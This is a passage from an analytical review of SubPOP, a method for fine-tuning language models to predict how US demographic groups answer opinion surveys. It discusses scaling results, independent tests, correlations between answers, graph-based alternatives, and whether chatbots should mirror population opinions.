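Survey designers want to predict responses to future surveys, but neither test set measures how well the models do this. The OpinionQA questions come from 14 Pew waves, 12 of which are older than all the training data. The other two waves fall within the training period, as does the 2022 General Social Survey. The models are therefore mostly predicting older opinions from newer ones. This is a fair test of how well they predict answers to new questions, but not of whether their predictions would stay accurate if public opinion changed after training.

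Suh and colleagues list change over time and combinations of traits as open questions. Combinations are hard to test because the groups quickly become very small. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) left them out of *SIMBENCH* for this reason, even though they had 20 datasets. The best of the 45 models they tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8 on a scale where 0 is a uniform prediction and 100 is perfect. Larger models generally scored higher.

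### More data and larger models

To test the effect of dataset size, Suh and colleagues trained the three smaller models on random samples of SubPOP-Train. Training on a quarter of the data produced 72% to 78% of the improvement from training on all of it. Adding more data continued to improve predictions, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

A power law fitted to these results predicts that Mistral-7B's distance would fall from 0.096 to 0.07 with 25 times as much data, or by roughly 7% with each doubling. This estimate is speculative because the fit uses five dataset sizes that span only a factor of four.

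The data would also be hard to get. Twenty-five times SubPOP-Train is about 80,000 questions, and Pew would need more than 60 years to ask that many at the rate of the waves in the dataset. Other pollsters could supply some of them, and splitting the existing answers into more groups would provide more examples without any new questions. The experiment doesn't show whether new questions or more groups would be more useful. Suh and colleagues don't say whether they sampled whole questions or pairs of a question and a group. A random quarter of the pairs would still contain almost every question, with five or six groups for each.

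Larger base models can also improve predictions. In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) tested 85 models with the same architecture and source of training text but different amounts of training compute (the number of calculations used in training). One task was to predict how groups defined by a combination of seven traits, including country, age, education and religiosity, answered the World Values Survey. Errors fell steadily as compute increased 100-fold.

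Among 35 publicly available base models with up to 70 billion parameters, those with better scores on general benchmarks were usually better at predicting opinions in Canada, where benchmark performance explained 60% of the variation between models. It explained only 6% for Pakistan and 8% for Myanmar. The relationship was stronger for places whose largest cities appeared more often in a sample of web text, so general progress in AI will probably improve predictions least for the populations that web text mentions least.

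Ziems and colleagues estimate that 83 times more compute could bring the KL divergence for Myanmar from 0.48 to nearly zero. This assumes that each tenfold increase in compute reduces the divergence by the same amount. Under the power law they use elsewhere, the same slope would reduce the divergence by only about two-thirds. Some of their groups also have as few as 30 respondents per question, so even a perfect model of the population wouldn't match the survey exactly.

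Predicting change over time looks much harder. Ziems and colleagues gave models people's answers from earlier rounds of a long-running US study and asked for their answers in 2019. The best model was right 65% of the time, and they estimate that another five percentage points would take over 1,000 times more compute. They also had models predict choices in psychology experiments, and expect scale alone to help little with at least a third of the experiments, including some on risk aversion. Even after fine-tuning, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did no better than much smaller ones on most of the hardest experiments.

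These results are for individuals' answers and choices, so they don't directly measure how accurate SubPOP's group predictions would remain over time. But they suggest that a larger base model is more likely to help predict answers to new questions than future opinions. SubPOP's results suggest that fine-tuning and size partly substitute for each other. Llama-3-70B was 0.035 ahead of Llama-2-7B on OpinionQA before fine-tuning, but only 0.012 ahead afterwards.

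### Outside tests of the released models

Suh and colleagues released their LoRA adapters, and two other teams have tested them. Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025), in *Prompts to Proxies*, ran one on 208 OpinionQA questions for the same 22 groups. It scored 0.107, close to the published range of 0.094 to 0.106 for the full test set, so the main result held up when another team tested it.

Wang and colleagues compared the adapter with their own method, which doesn't involve fine-tuning. They prompt a model to answer a survey as a few hundred invented people with varied traits and values. They then weight these people so that their combined answers match a real group's answers to some of the questions, and use the same weights to predict the group's other answers. The best version of this method scored 0.107, the same as the adapter. This is a good result for SubPOP, because the adapter matched that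 score without using any of the group's real answers, while the other method used them for most of the survey.

SubPOP did much worse on the World Values Survey. Wang and colleagues tested it on 16 questions for 10 US groups and measured the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predicted and real shares. The error was 0.0249 for SubPOP and between 0.0088 and 0.0129 for versions of their own method. The square roots of these figures give a typical error of about 16 percentage points for SubPOP and 9 to 11 for their method.

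Their method again had an advantage, because they had fitted its weights to other answers from the World Values Survey. They accept that SubPOP might need training on that survey too. They also give no score for the base model without the adapter, so it isn't clear how fine-tuning on Pew data affected the predictions. Still, success on the General Social Survey evidently doesn't guarantee accurate predictions for every survey of Americans.

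In the best version of the method in this test, weights fitted to each group gave an error of 0.0088. Weights fitted to the whole US population in a later round of the survey, and used unchanged for every group, gave an error of 0.0092. On these questions, a good prediction for Americans as a whole was almost as accurate as a separate prediction for each group, so a low average error is weak evidence that a model can predict how groups differ.

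Mao, Tao and Wang (2025), in *MindVote*, moved further from SubPOP's training data. Their benchmark has 3,918 polls from Reddit and the Chinese platform Weibo, on subjects from video games to job security. Half are translations of the other half. They report one minus the Wasserstein distance, so higher is better here:

| Model | SubPOP version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 0.774 | 0.807 |
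| Mistral-7B | 0.782 | 0.808 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.805 | 0.844 |

A uniform prediction scored 0.701, and the best model in the study, OpenAI's o3, scored 0.892. Mao and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on surveys makes models worse at predicting opinion on social media.

The comparison doesn't support this conclusion, because the two versions differ in more than the survey training. The SubPOP models are base models with an adapter, while the models they are compared with are instruction-tuned. The prompt also favours the instruction-tuned models, because it requires step-by-step reasoning and a prediction in JSON, whereas SubPOP trains a model to produce a single letter. The prompt also describes the platform and its users instead of naming one trait.

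The results by topic also suggest that the format is the problem. On social issues, which are closest to Pew's questions, the SubPOP models were still 0.026 to 0.033 behind, only slightly less than on other topics. If unfamiliar subjects were the main difficulty, the models should have nearly caught up on social issues. In Suh and colleagues' few-shot test, base models writing their predictions in JSON did little better than a uniform prediction, so the SubPOP models' scores on MindVote are respectable for a format they never trained on. A fairer test would compare the same base model with and without the adapter, using the letter probabilities in both cases.

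## Objections to simulating populations and to calling it alignment

A better prompt format or a larger model could lower SubPOP's error, but some objections would remain even if its predictions were perfect.

### Links between answers

SubPOP predicts one question at a time, so its scores don't measure whether people who give a certain answer to one question tend to give a certain answer to another. Suppose half of a group supports building more wind farms and half supports building more nuclear power stations. The same people might support both, or supporters of one might mostly oppose the other:

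| | Support both | Wind only | Nuclear only | Neither | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% | +0.6 |
| Group B | 10% | 40% | 40% | 10% | −0.6 |
| Answers simulated separately | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 |

In all three rows, 50% support each policy. But a bill that paid for both would have the full support of 40% of group A and only 10% of group B. If shares *p* and *q* support the two policies and a share *s* supports both, the correlation is

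$$r = \frac{s - pq}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}}$$

Knowing *p* and *q* only limits *s* to the range from max(0, *p* + *q* − 1) to min(*p*, *q*). When both are 50%, the correlation can be anything from −1 to 1.

The last row shows the result of drawing simulated answers from SubPOP's predictions for each question separately. More training data of the same kind wouldn't show how answers to different questions are linked among people within a group, because each example contains one group and one question. The data do contain links that come from differences between groups. If Democrats support both policies more than Republicans do, the predictions can reflect that.

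In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) tested whether simulated opinions reproduce the links between answers to different questions. They compared two ways of making phi-3, a small instruction-tuned model, answer as a member of a group. One described the group in the prompt, and the other used OpinionGPT, a version of phi-3 with a separate LoRA adapter for each group. The adapters were trained on posts from Reddit forums such as r/AskAGerman. For each of ten groups, including Germans, women and conservatives, they collected 500 answers to each of 193 questions from the World Values Survey.

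OpinionGPT predicted the answers to individual questions better than prompting did for eight of the ten groups. Williams and colleagues then took each group's average answer to the roughly 175 questions with ordered options and calculated how strongly each pair of questions was correlated across the groups. The match between the simulated and human correlations was only 0.09 for OpinionGPT and 0.16 for prompting, where 1 is a perfect match. The match between two random halves of the human respondents was 0.999. When the researchers combined the questions into 12 topics, the match with the human correlations fell to −0.02 for OpinionGPT and rose to 0.24 for prompting.

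This is a good reason not to rely on average accuracy alone, but the test doesn't measure the problem in the table above. It correlates group averages rather than individuals' answers, so a model that predicted every group's answers perfectly would also get every correlation right. The low scores mean that errors in the group averages distorted the pattern of differences between groups. They also may not apply to SubPOP, which uses one adapter for all groups. Williams and colleagues suggest that OpinionGPT's separate adapters let the groups drift apart.

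The best reply to the objection is to train on individuals. In *Beyond the Mean*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on the answers of 74 people to a South Korean survey about COVID-19 misinformation, then predicted the answers of the other 1,392. They checked whether 12 characteristics, such as age and open-mindedness, correlated with the ability to tell true claims from false ones in the same way in the predicted answers as in the real ones. The best version scored 0.85 on a measure where 1 means every correlation has the right direction and size. It got the direction right for 11 of the 12 characteristics, but made the correlations about 28% too strong on average.

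That version had an extra layer that chose between the answer options. A model trained with ordinary LoRA to write its answer as text scored only 0.60. The original model scored 0.80 when prompted with one question at a time, so fine-tuning added little. Accuracy also varied between demographic groups. Still, language models can evidently capture links between answers, and Pew publishes the individual answers that a successor to SubPOP would need.

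Correlations between answers don't matter for deciding which groups to over-sample, but they do matter for testing analysis code. A regression on separately simulated answers would find no relationships within groups, even where real respondents have strong ones.

### Is a language model necessary?

Suh, Moon and Chang, who also co-wrote SubPOP, have asked whether this kind of prediction needs a language model. In *Graph-Based Alternatives to LLMs for Human Simulation* (2025), they built a model called GEMS with about a thousandth as many parameters as the language models they compared it with.

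GEMS treats a survey as a network. Each person, demographic group and answer option is a point, and lines connect people to their groups and to the answers they chose. The model learns a list of numbers for each point by repeatedly combining information from the points connected to it. During training, it hides some of the lines between people and answers and learns to predict them. If z_u is the list for a person and z_c the list for an answer option, the predicted probability of that answer is

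$$p(c \mid u) = \frac{e^{z_u \cdot z_c/\tau}}{\sum_{c'} e^{z_u \cdot z_{c'}/\tau}}$$

The sum covers all the options for the question, and τ controls how concentrated the probabilities are. For questions in the training data, GEMS never uses the text. If people who choose one answer usually choose a particular answer to another question, GEMS can learn this without any information about what the answers mean.

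Suh, Moon and Chang compared GEMS with fine-tuned language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and with XGBoost, a standard method for tables of data that combines many decision trees. These are the percentages of individual answers that each method predicted correctly on OpinionQA:

| Task | GEMS | Best fine-tuned language model | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in people's missing answers | 57.0% | 56.8% | 50.2% |
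| New people, familiar questions | 50.7% | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| New questions | 50.1% | 51.8% | not possible |

Random guessing would get 27.9%. For new people, the three methods are within 0.6 percentage points of each other. Accuracy is probably limited by how much a demographic profile reveals about a person's opinions, and a language model's general knowledge doesn't raise that limit.

The objection is weaker for new questions, which are SubPOP's main use. A new question has no links to any person in GEMS's graph, so GEMS has to estimate the numbers that represent its answers from a language model's internal representation of the text. GEMS therefore still needs a language model for these questions, although it takes little compute.

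The language model's lead on new questions is also uncertain. Its accuracy varied by about 1.5 points between random splits of the data, and averaging 11 GEMS models raised their accuracy to 51.65%. Both methods used people's answers to other questions. A language model given only people's demographic traits, which is closer to SubPOP's setup, was 47.9% accurate.

Accuracy counts only whether a model's most likely answer is correct, so none of these figures measures how well a model predicts the distribution of a group's answers, which is SubPOP's task. GEMS also produces probabilities, so researchers could average them over a group and score the result by Wasserstein distance. Until someone does, GEMS is a strong argument against using a language model to fill gaps in an existing survey, but a much weaker one against using it to try out new questions.

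### Replacing respondents or adding to them

Researchers often justify simulated participants by showing that a model reproduces human results in one setting, then treat its answers as interchangeable with people's in a related one. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) argues that success in the first setting can't rule out systematic errors in the second. The model might also have done well in the first because it had memorised the published results.

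In a replication of 156 experiments, language models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects. That figure alone makes the simulations look much more reliable than they were, because depending on the model, up to 83% of the effects that weren't significant in people were significant in the simulation.

Simulating more people doesn't correct a model's bias. If a model overstates support for a policy by eight percentage points, a million simulated answers will give a very precise estimate that is eight points too high. A researcher also can't tell from SubPOP's good average score on OpinionQA how wrong the prediction for a particular new question is, or in which direction.

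Hullman and colleagues accept simulations for exploratory work, such as finding flaws in a study's design or choosing which hypotheses to test on people. Suh and colleagues propose SubPOP for this kind of use. In the GEMS paper, Suh, Moon and Chang add that simulated responses "must not replace human participants" even when accurate, and oppose deployment without informed consent and human oversight.

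There is also a way to use predictions in the final results. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, combine a survey with a much larger file, such as census data, that records people's traits but not their opinions. A model predicts everyone's answer, *f*, from these traits. The survey, which also has the real answers, *Y*, then corrects the predictions:

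$$\text{corrected estimate} = \bar f_{\text{file}} + \big(\bar Y_{\text{survey}} - \bar f_{\text{survey}}\big)$$

A bar means an average, so the part in brackets is the real average in the survey minus the predicted one. In an invented example, the model predicts 58% support for a policy in the census file and 61% among the survey respondents, but 53% of the respondents support it. The model is eight points too high for the respondents, so the corrected estimate is 58 − 8 = 50%. This is lower than the survey's 53% because the survey happened to include too many people with traits that go with support.

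The correction removes the model's bias on average, as long as both sources represent the same population. Better predictions make the result more precise. If the predictions explain a share R² of the variation in people's answers and the large file is big enough, a survey of *n* people is as precise as an ordinary survey of about *n*/(1 − R²) people. With an R² of 0.10, 1,000 interviews are as precise as about 1,111 ordinary ones.

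Wei and Zhu tested this on 83 outcomes from the General Social Survey and the National Health Interview Survey. Models trained on survey data improved estimates of averages as much as surveying about 7–12% more people would have. Language models helped less, and the gains were generally smaller for opinions than for health.

In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), including Serina Chang, who is also an author of the SubPOP paper, tried the correction with models fine-tuned on SubPOP. They used two Pew questions from later waves than any in SubPOP's training data. One asked people to compare their standard of living with their parents', and the other asked how well Supreme Court justices keep their political views out of major decisions.

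Without correction, the estimated average answers were off by 45% and 33%. The second error is about 1.2 points on a four-point scale, much larger than SubPOP's usual error. This may be partly because Krsteski and colleagues simulated individuals with 25 recorded traits, whereas SubPOP's training prompts contain only one trait.

Correcting the predictions with 100 human answers reduced the errors to 4% and 3%. But the predictions made those 100 answers only as informative as about 102 answers alone, so almost all the information came from the people. Krsteski and colleagues had let the data determine how much weight to give the predictions. When they gave the predictions full weight, the estimates became less precise than estimates from the human answers alone.

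Krsteski and colleagues also found that a team with a fixed number of human answers should use most of them for correction rather than for fine-tuning. SubPOP has an advantage because it fine-tunes on surveys that already exist. But the answers used for correction have to be new to the model. Choi and colleagues point out that a model that has memorised them will appear to have no error to correct.

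Correction therefore resolves the objection for a survey already under way. It can't help with a draft question that nobody has answered, and for a small group it requires answers from the people who are hard to recruit.

### Predicting opinions and sharing them

A pollster can predict how a group will answer without agreeing with the group or caring about its interests. SubPOP trains this ability in language models. The same predictions could help a government avoid a policy that a group would dislike, or help a campaign find the message most likely to mislead that group.

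An assistant whose own answers follow a population's opinions differs from a model that predicts those opinions on request, because the assistant expresses them even when nobody has asked what a group thinks. Suh and colleagues distinguish their work from most research on pluralistic alignment, and they accept that training a model on people's opinions doesn't necessarily align it with those people's values.

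Wu and Bodhwani nevertheless classify SubPOP as distributional pluralism at the level of subgroups. Both descriptions are reasonable, because distributional pluralism only requires the model's probabilities to match the group's, whether those probabilities are a forecast or the model's own answers.

The two goals also require different data, because surveys record people's opinions and comparisons of chatbot responses record what people want a chatbot to write. Someone who strongly opposes abortion may still want a chatbot to explain both sides, and a survey about abortion wouldn't reveal that preference.

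Training on surveys could still change how an assistant behaves in general. Jo (2026) tested this in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* by fine-tuning a 1-billion-parameter, instruction-tuned Llama model on OpinionQA. The prompts didn't name a group, so the model was learning to answer like the US public as a whole. As in SubPOP, the training adjusted the probabilities of the answer letters.

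The training carried over well to other survey questions. The average Wasserstein distance was 0.22 before training and 0.13 on unseen questions afterwards. Jo also trained the model on one of eight topics at a time, which improved its predictions on the other seven in nearly every case. Training on politics or COVID-19 especially helped with questions about trust in institutions.

The effect of fine-tuning didn't visibly carry over to conversation. Jo collected 100 responses to each of eight open-ended questions, including questions about the death penalty and universal healthcare, and found no discernible difference between the original and fine-tuned models. After fine-tuning, scores on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge fell in almost all the topics shown. Jo suspects that training on answer letters interfered with the model's use of letters in other tests.

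A second experiment used short written answers from the game show *Family Feud*. General-knowledge scores rose this time, but the model cut off about a third of its stories early and consistently left out the punchlines of its jokes.

This is one very small model, and reading the responses for general trends could miss a modest shift in the opinions they express. But the results fit the training, which rewards assigning the right probability to each answer letter after a survey question and doesn't directly reward what the model writes in a paragraph on the death penalty. A good score on OpinionQA is therefore weak evidence about the opinions an assistant will express in conversation.

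### Should an assistant match a population?

Part of the case for matching population shares is that models already lean towards some groups' opinions, usually without anyone having chosen which. Survey results are public, so people who disagree with a developer can check them. Matching them also keeps minority views from disappearing. If 55% of people hold an opinion and a chatbot expresses it every time, a narrow majority looks like a consensus to the chatbot's users.

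The share of people who believe something doesn't determine whether it is true or right. If 30% of the public believes a false claim about vaccines, an assistant shouldn't assert it in 30% of conversations. An assistant that matched public opinion on moral questions would have defended segregation wherever most people supported it. Suh and colleagues warn that indiscriminately training a model to match people's opinions can cause severe harm.

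Matching population shares also does little for the individual user, because the variety appears only across many conversations. Someone who asks once gets one opinion, more or less at random. An answer that explains the main positions and how many people hold each would be more useful, and SubPOP's predictions could help write it where no survey exists. Population shares seem to be a good target for forecasts and a useful check for political bias, but a poor rule for what an assistant should say.

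Anyone who does want to match a population has to choose one. Wu and Bodhwani treat this as a separate decision from what the model should do about disagreement. If every person belongs to exactly one group *g*, the overall distribution is a weighted average of the groups' distributions:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_g w_g\, P(y \mid x, g)$$

Suppose 80% of one group and 20% of another support a policy, and the first group makes up 90% of the population. The target is 50% if each group counts equally and 74% if each person counts equally.

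SubPOP's 22 groups can't simply be added up in this way, because one person can belong to several of them and the groups for region and education leave many people out. The dataset also gives every group the same number of training examples, which is sensible for learning to predict small groups but would be a strange way to decide what an assistant should say.

The choice of country matters even more for a chatbot that people use worldwide. Pew's panel represents adults in the United States. A developer could instead match the opinions of each user's country, all the chatbot's users, or the people affected by a particular decision. These options would produce different answers on subjects such as religion and gun ownership. SubPOP's users name the group they want to know about, but a developer who sets an assistant's default answers has to choose whose opinions to match.
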